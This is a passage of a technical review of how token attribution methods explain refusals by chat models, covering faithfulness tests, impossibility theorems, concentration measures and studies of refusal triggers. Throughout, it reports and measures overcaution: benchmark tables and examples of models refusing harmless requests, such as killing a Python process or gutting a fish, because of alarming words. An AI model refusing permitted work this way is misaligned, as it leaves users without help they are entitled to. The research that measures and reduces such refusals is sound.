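|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 94.0% / 39.0% | 95.4% / 40.5% | 96.8% / 50.0% | 97.9% / 43.2% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 86.8% / 28.5% | 92.1% / 30.5% | 96.4% / 44.0% | 97.5% / 32.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 88.4% / 65.0% | 91.5% / 68.5% | 93.6% / 78.5% | 96.8% / 68.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.6% / 68.5% | 93.0% / 71.0% | 96.0% / 71.5% | 98.7% / 70.0% |

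Every intervention raised both rates on every model. We would expect this if the same words contribute to both correct and false refusals. "Strangle" is evidence of danger in both the question about a person and the question about Christmas lights, so reducing its influence weakens both refusals.

Refusals of safe prompts depend more on the flagged words than refusals of unsafe prompts do, though. Attention steering on Llama-2-13B-Chat removed about 73% of the refusals of safe prompts but only 22% of the refusals of unsafe ones, probably because an unsafe prompt has more than one sign of harm. When steering suppresses "strangle", the unsafe prompt still contains "person", while "Christmas lights" in the safe prompt gives the model little reason to refuse.

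Rephrasing separated the two groups better, removing about 81% of the false refusals on that model and 5% of the correct ones. A rewriter can describe untangling lights without any violent word, but a faithful paraphrase of a request to hurt someone still describes hurting someone. Rephrasing is still a poor test of an attribution because it changes many words at once and may make a harmless intent more explicit, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing the flagged word.

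Attention steering is a better test because it doesn't change the prompt's text, but it lacks a control that suppresses random words. Without one, we can't rule out that disturbing the model's attention anywhere in the prompt makes refusals less likely. If steering away from random words also raised safe compliance from 86.8% to about 96%, the SHAP scores would have contributed nothing to the increase. The logit suppression is another possible cause of the increase.

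*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* uses a control of this kind for a different measurement. The paper measures how strongly parts of the network push towards a list of refusal words and away from a list of compliance words, then repeats the measurement with 16 pairs of random lists of the same size. Half of the random lists also match the original tokens in the length of their output vectors. The paper reports the real effect divided by the median random effect, so a value near 1 means the effect isn't specific to refusal words. The equivalent control for XSB would be to suppress an equal number of unflagged words in each prompt.

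I would also be cautious about small differences in the table. Some of the percentages don't give whole numbers of prompts (44.0% of 240 is 105.6), and the paper doesn't explain what averaging or subset produced them. The two Llama 3 models answered about two thirds of the "unsafe" prompts before any intervention, which suggests some of those prompts are borderline.

### Deletion and insertion tests

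Researchers usually test faithfulness by removing tokens in the order that an attribution ranks them. In a *deletion test*, the researcher removes the highest-ranked token, scores the prompt, then removes the next one as well, and continues until no tokens are left. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly. An *insertion test* starts with every token hidden and restores them in the same order, so the score should rise quickly.

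The area under the curve summarises each test. Suppose a five-word prompt has a refusal score of 4. Removing its words one at a time in method A's order gives scores of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, while method B's order gives 4, 3, 3, 1 and 0. Method A does better on the deletion test because its average is lower, at 0.2 against 2.2. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applies the same procedure to whole sentences in prompts for Llama 3 and Qwen 3, replacing each removed sentence with end-of-sequence tokens.

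Two related measures use a fixed set of highlighted tokens, $E$, instead of a full ranking. With $s(S)$ again standing for the score when the model sees only the tokens in $S$, they are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(N) - s(N \setminus E), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(N) - s(E)$$

Removing the important tokens should lower the score, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only those tokens should preserve the score, so sufficiency should be low. A claim that a few words cause a refusal needs both results. If either of two words is enough to trigger a refusal, then one of them alone passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test. If the model refuses only when both words are present, one alone passes the comprehensiveness test but fails the sufficiency test.

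A deletion curve can also be flat because of the model's default answer. In an example from *Robust Infidelity* (2023), a sentiment classifier gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99% probability of being positive. With little more than "and" and "words" left, the probability was still 86%. Removing the top-ranked words never changed the classification, even though the ranking had identified the most important ones. A chat model that tends to refuse unintelligible prompts would produce a flat curve too.

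Many attribution methods do badly on these tests. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared them with random search, which tries random sets of tokens and keeps the set that does best. Each method could use about 1,000 passes through the model. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, keeping only the tokens chosen by integrated gradients lowered a BERT classifier's confidence by 43.8 percentage points, while keeping only those found by random search did not lower it at all.

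Random search has an advantage here because it directly optimises the measure used to evaluate it. Still, anyone who can run 1,000 passes on one refused prompt might learn more by trying sets of words than by computing a careful ranking. Of the methods Hase and colleagues tried, only their own local search consistently beat random search.

### Prompts that nobody would write

All of these tests give the model damaged text. Text like "How do I [blank] up a [blank]?" is rare in a chat model's training data, so the model's response to it may have little to do with how it processes ordinary questions. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in the classifier's training data. The classifier's output for that token depends on arbitrary factors such as the random initialisation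 of its weights, and so does every attribution computed with the mask.

With refusals, the error could make a word's contribution look too small or too large. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that unnatural text can itself cause a refusal. Masking a real trigger would then leave the refusal score high, and the trigger would appear to contribute little. But if the model responds to a garbled prompt by asking what the user meant, masking almost any word lowers the refusal score, and harmless words appear to contribute to the refusal.

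The choice of replacement affects how bad the problem is. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from classification inputs in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy. Using a mask token or blocking attention to the removed tokens reduced accuracy the least. Setting embeddings to zero, a common baseline for integrated gradients, lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did. Llama-style chat models have no mask token from pretraining, so they can't use BERT's mildest replacement in the same form.

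Hase and colleagues' remedy was to include masked inputs in training. This lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points. It also lowered comprehensiveness by as much as 24 points for the same search method, so some of the earlier scores had come from the strangeness of the inputs. An outside researcher can't retrain a commercial chat model this way, and a retrained copy of an open model is a different model from the one whose refusals needed explaining. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) raises the same objection to tests that delete important words from the training data and retrain. Those tests also can't show whether an attribution is bad or other words in the dataset carry the same information.

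*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. It must predict the effects of a specified kind of intervention within some tolerance, and the intervention must be valid, which for masking means that the model saw masked text during training. Masking methods fail the second condition, and gradient methods fail the first because the effect of a tiny change to an embedding doesn't predict the effect of replacing a word.

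Gentler masking helps only a little. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examined a test that drops each token at random, with a probability that depends on its attribution score. Attribution methods that assign higher scores overall kept more of the text, which inflated their results. On film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average and got a better sufficiency result than integrated gradients, which kept 18.

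Huang and Chan corrected this by making every method keep the same expected number of words. Random attributions then came last on sufficiency, averaged over five datasets, for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. But on comprehensiveness they still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random attributions only when the test kept more than half of the words.

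That last result is a problem for any claim that a few tokens decide a refusal, because that claim is about what happens when very few words remain. Huang and Chan couldn't tell whether the models needed more context to do the task or the methods had ranked the top words in the wrong order. Their tasks were sentiment, question answering and open-ended writing. Refusals might behave differently, but that would need to be tested.

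### Formal limits

Better masking would not remove every problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the change in score from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model's score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

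Imagine a user who sees only a word's contribution and wants to know whether changing the word would affect the refusal. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the user says yes when it would, and *specificity* the probability that the user says no when it wouldn't. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, Bilodeau and colleagues showed that in the worst case

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

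Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit.

For example, suppose only the last word of the prompt "How do I blow up a ...?" varies, and the refusal score is 4 with "house", 4 with a padding token and −3 with "balloon". If padding is the baseline, a complete method has to give "house" a contribution of 4 − 4 = 0, even though changing it to "balloon" prevents the refusal. Now suppose that padding scores −3 and "house", "shed" and "garage" all score 4. The contribution of "house" is then 7, but changing it to "shed" or "garage" doesn't change the score. The proof generalises this by constructing a model for any combination of contribution and behaviour near the input.

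The theorem covers the worst case over a class of models, so it doesn't prove that SHAP is useless for a particular version of Llama. Attribution methods might do better than the worst case on trained models, and Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but not with language models. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

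Their solution is to choose a precise question and query the model many times. In their example, reliably detecting whether a model responds to any of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. Testing words can take fewer evaluations if the question covers only a short list of substitutes. Trying ten replacements for each word of a 20-word prompt takes 200 evaluations. Leave-one-out isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but it only shows what happens with the particular replacement used.

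Another obstacle is that reading contributions as amounts that each token adds treats the model as additive. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved that simple transformers can't represent additive functions of their tokens, apart from trivial ones. An attention head's weights sum to 1, so its output is the same for one copy of a word as for five, whereas an additive model would add the word's contribution each time.

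The proof ignores token positions, but Leemann and colleagues found the same mismatch in practical models that include them. They propose giving each token two numbers, a value for its effect on its own and an importance for its weight when combined with others. In the question about killing a Python process, suppose "killing" has a value of 6 and "Python" a value of −6. With equal weights, they average to 0. If "Python" has three times the weight, the average is −3 and the model answers. A single contribution for "killing" would hide how its influence depends on the other tokens. An additive attribution may still be a reasonable approximation for small edits to one prompt.

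Correlated words also make attributions harder to trust. Suppose two words nearly always appear together in the harmful requests used for safety training. One training run might produce a model that relies on the first word, and another an equally good model that relies on the second. If a ranking of the words' importance is the same for both models, it is wrong about at least one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves the general result that, when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features. This matters little for explaining one released model, but it is a reason not to assume that the next version will have the same triggers.

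### A causal audit of neurons

The most thorough test of attributions for refusal examines neurons rather than prompt tokens. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ranked the rows of a model's weight matrices, each of which produces one number in a layer's output. They used matched harmful and benign prompts to find rows that favoured compliance specifically on the harmful ones, then set the top-ranked rows to zero. If the ranking was right, the model should start refusing harmful prompts and keep answering benign ones.

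It largely did. Llama-3.1-8B originally refused 48.8% of the hateful prompts and fewer in the other four categories. After the edit, the model refused 82% to 95% of prompts about hate and crime and at most 8% of the matched benign prompts. These results came from integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the score backwards through the network one layer at a time), and a combination of the two.

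Eswar and colleagues also included the control that XSB lacks. For one of the methods, relevance propagation, they zeroed the same number of rows in each layer but chose them at random, three times per category. For crime prompts, the refusal rate was 92.6% with the real selection and averaged 26.4% with the random ones. For medical prompts, the rates were 76.8% and 0.3%. They had tuned the edit's settings for the real selection and reused them for the controls, which slightly favours the real selection, but tuning is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

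Some of their other results show that a ranking can be highly repeatable and still be wrong. Ranking rows by average activation gave almost the same order whatever sample of text they used, with a rank correlation of 0.994 between a small sample and a large one. Yet zeroing the top-ranked rows *reduced* refusals of hateful prompts from 48.8% to 12.4%.

Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that either is wrong. The top 1% of rows chosen by integrated gradients and by relevance propagation overlapped by only 3% to 6% (shared rows as a share of all rows on either list), but both selections installed refusal. Many different sets of rows can install refusal, so finding one doesn't identify *the* mechanism. Eswar and colleagues deliberately did not test whether any set was necessary. Integrated gradients outperformed relevance propagation in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama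 models, while the methods split the comparisons evenly on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

The edit looked selective on the matched prompts but much less so on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult harmless requests, where refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The researchers also selected rows using the first tokens of refusals and judged responses with a classifier that is sensitive to refusal phrases, so part of the measured effect could be a change of wording.

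The tests of sufficiency and specificity also work for tokens, as does repeating the experiment on other models. Necessity is easier to test for tokens than for neurons, since removing a few words takes only one extra forward pass. Random controls can't be matched by layer, because a prompt has no layers. The control for "strangle" should instead be another content word chosen at random from the same prompt. Masking "the" would change the sentence so little that almost any verb would seem unusually important by comparison.

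### Checks for a claim about tokens

A credible claim that certain words caused a refusal should pass these checks:

1. Removing the words lowers the refusal score much more than removing the same number of random content words from the same prompt.
2. The result holds with at least two kinds of replacement, one of which leaves a natural sentence.
3. If the claim is that these words are enough, the refusal survives when neutral wording replaces the rest of the prompt.
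4. Sampled full responses change along with the score.
5. The researcher tests the words in harmful and harmless prompts and reports both results.
6. Any claim about language models in general holds for more than one model family.

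## How unevenly the contributions are spread

The claim that a few tokens cause a refusal is vague unless researchers state how many tokens they mean and how much of the refusal those tokens account for. Once an attribution method has given every token a contribution, researchers can calculate both using measures economists use for income inequality.

### Measures of concentration

In an invented prompt of ten tokens, the contributions to the refusal score are 6, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and five zeros, which add up to 10.

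The *top-k share* is the fraction of the total that comes from the $k$ largest contributions. Here the top token has 60% and the top two have 80%. This is the easiest measure to explain, but someone has to choose $k$, and the share does not reflect how the rest is spread across the other tokens.

A *Lorenz curve* covers every $k$ at once. The researcher sorts the contributions from smallest to largest, $c_{(1)} \leq \dots \leq c_{(n)}$, and plots the share of the total that the $k$ smallest make up:

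$$L_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_{(i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_{(j)}}$$

In the example, the five smallest contributions make up none of the total, the eight smallest 20% and the nine smallest 40%. If all ten tokens contributed equally, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The *Gini coefficient* is twice the area between that diagonal and the actual curve, which works out as

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\, c_{(i)}}{n \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_{(j)}}$$

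For ten tokens, the multiplier $2i - n - 1$ runs from −9 for the smallest contribution to 9 for the largest. The tokens that contribute zero add nothing to the sum, and the rest give $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 + 1 \times 5 + 2 \times 7 + 6 \times 9 = 75$. Dividing by $10 \times 10$ gives a Gini coefficient of 0.75. Equal contributions would give 0. The maximum, when one token has the whole score, is $1 - 1/n$, so it is 0.9 for a ten-token prompt.

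The *effective number of tokens* is often easier to interpret. If $p_i$ is token $i$'s share of the total, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If four tokens contribute equally, the effective number is exactly 4, no matter how many other tokens contribute nothing. In the example, the squared shares add up to 0.415, so the effective number is about 2.4. The refusal is about as concentrated as one that depends equally on two or three tokens.

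### How prompts distort the figures

Small changes to the example can move these figures a long way, even when the refusal depends on the same words as before.

| Change to the ten-token prompt | Top-two share | Gini | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| One of the zeros becomes −4 | 133% | 1.85 | 0.6 |
| The top word splits into three tokens of 2 each | 40% | 0.56 | 5.7 |
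| 90 more tokens that contribute 0 | 80% | 0.98 | 2.4 |
| 90 more tokens that contribute 0.05 each | 55% | 0.67 | 5.0 |

The formulas assume that no contribution is negative, but a word like "balloon" can lower the refusal score. If one of the zero contributions were −4 instead, the total would fall to 6. The top two tokens, with 8 points, would then have 133% of the total, and the effective number of tokens would be 0.6. Neither result makes sense. If the contribution were −10, the total would be zero and all the measures would be undefined.

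Taking absolute values brings the figures back into range (71%, 0.68 and 3.4) but treats "balloon" as if it had supported the refusal. Dropping the negative values restores the original figures but hides the most informative word in the question. Reporting the positive and negative contributions separately, each with its own total, is better. The Token Sensitivity Score and gradient norms can't be split this way because they discard the sign.

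A refusal looks less concentrated when the tokenizer splits an important word into pieces. Two prompts that each depend on one word can therefore get very different concentration scores if only one of the words is split. Attributing the refusal to whole words avoids this.

Prompt length can make the contributions look more or less concentrated. Pasting a harmless paragraph in front of a question adds many tokens with contributions near zero. If they are exactly zero, the Gini coefficient rises almost to 1, while the top-two share and the effective number stay the same. If sampling error leaves a small positive value on each, the contributions look more spread out by all three measures. A Gini coefficient from a 100-token prompt therefore isn't comparable with one from a 10-token prompt, and an effective number should be reported with an estimate of the noise.

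### Evidence from pairs of prompts

Besides using attribution, a researcher can test whether one word decides a refusal by changing the word and seeing whether the response changes. XSTest and XSB apply this idea on a larger scale with pairs of safe and unsafe questions.

Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 safe questions, each a single English sentence, for each of ten types. Each type resembles an unsafe request in a different way. They varied the vocabulary within each type so that the results for a whole type would not depend on one awkward word, and they labelled all the responses by hand. The table gives the percentage of safe questions of each type that each model fully refused, so one question is 4%.

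| Type of safe question | Example | Llama 2, original instructions | Llama 2, no instructions | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms | Buying a can of coke | 28 | 8 | 0 |
| Figurative language | Making someone explode with laughter | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Safe targets | Gutting a fish | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Safe contexts | Building a weapon in Minecraft | 96 | 60 | 0 |
| Definitions | What LSD is | 40 | 4 | 4 |
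| Real discrimination, nonsense group | Why white grapes should not have kids | 60 | 28 | 0 |
| Nonsense discrimination, real group | Why gay people cannot time-travel | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Historical events | The Trail of Tears | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| Privacy of public figures | Elizabeth II's date of birth | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Privacy of fictional characters | James Bond's social security number | 44 | 16 | 52 |

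The effect of an alarming word depends on the rest of the prompt. Removing Meta's system prompt cut Llama 2's full refusals from 38% to 14%, although the questions were the same. Llama 2 now explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft, but oddly refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers because it considered this inappropriate.

The pairs also give a rough count of how often a small edit mattered. With the original instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 199 of the 200 unsafe questions and partly refused the other. It fully answered 101 of the 250 safe ones, so in those cases a minimal edit was enough to separate an answer from a refusal. It at least partly refused the other 149, which suggests that the words they shared with the unsafe versions were enough to cause the refusal.

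Only the 149 are mistakes. A model that understood every question perfectly would also answer the question about the balloon and refuse the one about the house, so a correct decision can also depend on a single word. Llama 2 went wrong by giving "kill" more weight than the words that made the question safe.

A model may answer every safe question without being able to tell safe questions from unsafe ones. Without safety instructions, Mistral-7B fully refused only 0.8% of the safe questions, but it also fully answered 64% of the unsafe ones.

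A pair gives only one comparison per prompt, so it can't produce a Gini coefficient. If a model refuses to say how to kill a Python process, the cause could be "kill", the phrase "How do I kill", or an interaction between the wording and the standing instructions. Röttger and colleagues found that minimal changes to either the question or the instructions could flip a response, and they advised against drawing strong conclusions from single examples.

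### False refusals in current models

The table gives Jordan's August 2026 results for six commercial models as percentages of harmless prompts, with each prompt tried once. OR-Bench-Hard has 1,319 prompts, and the newer FalseReject has 1,187.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
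| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

A rate of 0.4% on XSTest is one question out of 250, but it doesn't prove that these models have stopped overreacting to words. Röttger and colleagues warned that their test can reveal a weakness but can't demonstrate a general strength. The questions have also been public since 2023, so developers have had time to train on similar ones.

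The table covers only refusals that the models wrote themselves. A separate filter blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Opus 5, so users would have seen a refusal rate of 23.6%. *RefusalBench*, which used biology prompts, included a control set of 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse. Every refusal from the four Anthropic models on that set came back as filtered content. An attribution computed on a model's weights can't explain a decision that a filter made.

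Developers also publish their own figures, often on easier requests. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's published results, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says the later Opus 5 has one of the lowest false-refusal rates of any recent model. That is compatible with Jordan's 23.6% only if Anthropic used easier requests or did not count requests that the filter blocked.

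Newer models don't always refuse less. On cybersecurity coding tasks, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic deliberately set its cybersecurity filters to block some benign uses. These filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

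Small open models do worse, and their false-refusal rates can depend more on the test set than on the model. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 5.2% on XSTest and 67.2% on OR-Bench for Llama-3-8B, 17.6% and 78.7% for Gemma-2-9B, and 4.0% and 30.6% for Qwen3-8B. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports 11.1% for Llama-3-8B on OR-Bench. The 67.2% corresponds to 886 of 1,319 prompts, the size of OR-Bench's hard subset, while the 11.1% probably covers the much larger full collection.

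Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones. On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.2% of toxic ones, so a model can be safe without overreacting to words. Airavata, a model developed in India, did worse on both measures, at 40.7% and 11.7%.

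### Are current models still reacting to single words?

Some false refusals look like reactions to a word. When a user wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage, Llama-3-8B declined to give a response that might be discriminatory. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts about Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of all benign prompts in the same test set. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that demographic keywords alone can trigger refusal. The heritage example fits that conclusion, but the rates don't identify the cause of the refusals because they compare different sentences about different groups. Swapping only the name of the group within a sentence would be a better test.

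Jordan has evidence that the topic words are often not enough to determine whether a model refuses. The models refused some prompts on one attempt and answered them on another. Most of these prompts asked for something usable, such as a procedure or a template. Jordan had 265 of them rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the model then answered 263 of them on all four attempts. By chance alone, about 29 would have been answered every time. The rewriting changed several words at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one token, but it suggests that these models respond to what the user wants done as well as to the subject.

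Word order can matter as much as word choice. Claude Opus 5.5's refusals of a gambling task depended on whether the gamble or the sure option came first. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* reports that neither the expected value nor the spread of the gambles explained the pattern. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were given the same calls and refused none. A list of trigger words would miss the cause because it would be identical for the two orders.

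### Concentrated compared with what?

A red-teaming paper from March 2026 reports that tokens contribute unevenly to refusal across models. This unevenness is expected, because most words carry little information in almost any classification. To answer "What is the capital of Australia?", a model needs "capital" and "Australia" but could manage without most of the other words. Refusal is unusual only if its contributions are more concentrated than those for other outputs on the same prompts.

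Contributions can look uneven by chance. If a stick is broken at nine random points, the two longest of the ten pieces make up 49% of its length on average, and the average Gini coefficient is 0.45. It would therefore not be unusual for two of ten tokens to account for half of a refusal score. The invented prompt's contributions to refusal are well above this level, at 80% and 0.75, but its contributions to a helpful answer might be too.

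A fair test would keep the model, the prompts and the attribution method the same and change only the score. For the question about killing a Python process, the researcher could first attribute the log-probability of a fixed refusal, then the log-probability of a fixed answer that names the right command. Both attributions divide a score among the same tokens, so prompt length and token splitting affect them equally. With $m$ prompts, the quantity of interest is the average difference

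$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left( G_j^{\text{refusal}} - G_j^{\text{other}} \right)$$

If $\bar{d}$ is close to zero, the concentration is a general property of short questions and has little to do with safety. Using several alternative outputs would be better than using one, since some may depend on a single word for reasons specific to those outputs.

The two scores being compared should have a similar range, because if one barely changes when the prompt is removed, its contributions are mostly noise and will look spread out. The prompts also can't all come from XSTest or similar sets, which contain many questions built so that one word separates the safe version from the unsafe one. On such prompts, the contributions to refusal ought to be unusually concentrated even in a model that interprets every prompt correctly.

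Yuan et al. and Liu et al. attributed refusals to tokens, but neither team reported whether these attributions were more concentrated than those for other outputs. No published study appears to have made this comparison, so the claim that refusal is unusually concentrated remains untested.

Work on mathematical reasoning shows how such a measurement could be done. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, studied where a small base model departs from a stronger reasoning model. They let Qwen3-0.6B-Base write solutions to problems from six mathematics test sets, then scored each token position by the cross-entropy between the two models' predictions:

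$$s_t = -\sum_v p_{\text{base}}(v) \log p_{\text{reasoning}}(v)$$

The Gini coefficient of 0.936 comes from computing a coefficient for each response, averaging within each test set, and then averaging the six results. Pooling the tokens from all responses instead would mix differences between problems with differences between positions.

The Gini coefficient here describes response tokens in a mathematical task, so it has no bearing on refusal. It also lacks the comparison that a measurement of refusal would need. The responses could run to thousands of tokens, so a coefficient close to 1 is possible, and two ordinary models might produce a similar value. Cross-entropy is also high wherever both models are equally unsure, even if they agree completely.

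Shen and colleagues then let the stronger model choose the token wherever the disagreement was high and had the small model write everything else. With about 4% of tokens replaced, average accuracy rose from 13.0% to 29.1%. Replacing 25% of tokens at random positions raised it only to 26.4%, and replacing the first 25% raised it to 25.7%. This experiment is more useful for refusal research than the Gini coefficient, because a high coefficient alone would not have shown that the top-ranked tokens made this much difference.

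## Which tokens act as triggers

A concentration figure doesn't identify which tokens account for most of a refusal score. Researchers call tokens that raise the chance of refusal *triggers*, and they use the term in two senses. A trigger can be a sensitive word such as "kill" or "bomb", as in the lexical overfitting that Röttger and colleagues described. It can also be harmless wording that happened to accompany harmful requests during safety training, such as "Can you help me" or "create a video".

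A sensitive word is at least some evidence of danger, even if the model gives it too much weight, but the phrase "create a video" is almost no evidence at all. An annotator marking the words likely to cause a refusal would probably skip it. If a phrase like this can become a trigger, so could the fixed tokens of the chat template and the formatting tokens of models that write out their reasoning.

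### Harmless wording from harmful requests

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies harmless wording that triggers refusals. It defines refusal triggers as the wording that remains in a harmful training request after the signs of harmful intent are removed. Its main example is a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as genuine customers. Only the fakery is harmful, but safety training pairs the whole request with a refusal, including harmless parts such as "Can you help me", the making of a video and the endorsement of a product.

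To extract this wording, they asked GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each request, then rewrite the request to keep those events and remove the harm. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o would answer it, and otherwise tried again. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o added that last phrase, so the result isn't strictly what remained of the original request. But the added phrase ought to make a refusal less likely, so it doesn't explain the refusals that followed.

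Xue and colleagues then fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B, which rarely refused anything, to refuse the original harmful requests. The training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

where the first term rewards refusing harmful requests and the second rewards answering benign ones. With $\alpha = 1$, the model sees only refusals. With $\alpha = 0.2$, most of the weight is on answers. GPT-4o also reworded each harmless remainder at three distances from the original. The table gives the percentage of these harmless requests that the model refused.

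| Wording tested | Before safety training | Harmful data only | Benign data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless remainder | 3.63 | 100 | 71.37 |
| Reworded, same content | 3.23 | 100 | 70.56 |
| Up to one element dropped | 3.21 | 99.60 | 64.26 |
| Any number of elements dropped | 2.01 | 96.39 | 45.38 |

The column for harmful data only has the most striking results but is the least informative, because a model trained only on refusals may have learned to refuse everything. The last column is better evidence because that model also had examples of answering. Its refusal rate falls by 26 percentage points as the wording moves away from the training requests, which is what we would expect if it had learned to associate refusal with the harmless content of those requests. Before training, the difference was less than two points, so the drop probably isn't just because vaguer requests attract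 fewer refusals.

The same experiment on Llama 2's chat model is harder to interpret. Xue and colleagues trained it with a short affirmative opening before each refusal, a method meant to make refusals depend less on the first few response tokens. With benign data mixed in, the trained model refused 66.94% of the original remainders and 31.73% of the most distant rewordings. But Meta had already safety-trained this model, and before the experiment it refused 22.18% of the original remainders and 3.21% of the most distant rewordings, so more than half of the gap was there from the start.

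Similarity to the training requests can't explain all the new refusals either. In the paper's main comparison, the Llama-3 model trained with generic benign data refused 95.75% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K test set, compared with 71.37% of the harmless remainders, although the two experiments may have used different settings. Maths problems have very little in common with requests to burgle an office, so this model seems to have been close to refusing by default.

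### Similarity inside the model

Xue and colleagues also looked for the triggers' influence in the model's activations. They ran Koala, a set of ordinary user questions, through the version of Llama 2 they had trained only on harmful data. For each question, they took the activation at the last prompt token in every layer from the 15th onwards and measured its cosine similarity to the activation for each harmless remainder. They averaged the similarities over the layers and then over the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most similar remainders.

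The questions the model refused were more similar to the remainders than the questions it answered were. The paper treats this as evidence that the remainders act as "anchors" for refusal.

A simpler explanation is that two refused prompts may look alike at the last prompt token because the model is about to refuse both, whatever they have in common as text. The model refused about 95% of the remainders, and a decision to refuse would already be visible in the activation at that token. Measuring the similarities in the model before safety training would remove this problem. If the questions that resembled the remainders before training were the ones refused afterwards, the refusals couldn't have caused the resemblance.

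### The remedy

If a model has learned to associate harmless wording with refusal, training it on examples where requests with the same wording are answered should weaken the association. Xue and colleagues tested this by using 248 requests built from the harmless remainders as the benign training data. They compared the result with training on about 22,000 generic instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The table gives the percentage of harmless test prompts that the Llama-3 model refused.

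| Test set | Before safety training | 22,000 generic examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 5 | 57.22 | 21.11 |
| JailbreakBench, benign half | 10 | 96 | 56 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 |

The matched examples worked far better, even though there were about ninety times fewer of them. But the model was somewhat less safe after training on them, answering 7.95% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, compared with 1.36% after training on the generic examples and 85.71% before the safety training.

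The paper claims that the method reduces false refusals below the level of the untuned model, but its results for this kind of training don't support that. Refusals on Koala rose from 5% before training to 21.11% after it, and the refusal rate didn't fall below its starting level on any other test set. The claim holds for two results from other training methods. One is a drop on Koala from 5% to 4.44%, a difference of one question if the set has 180 questions, as the percentages suggest.

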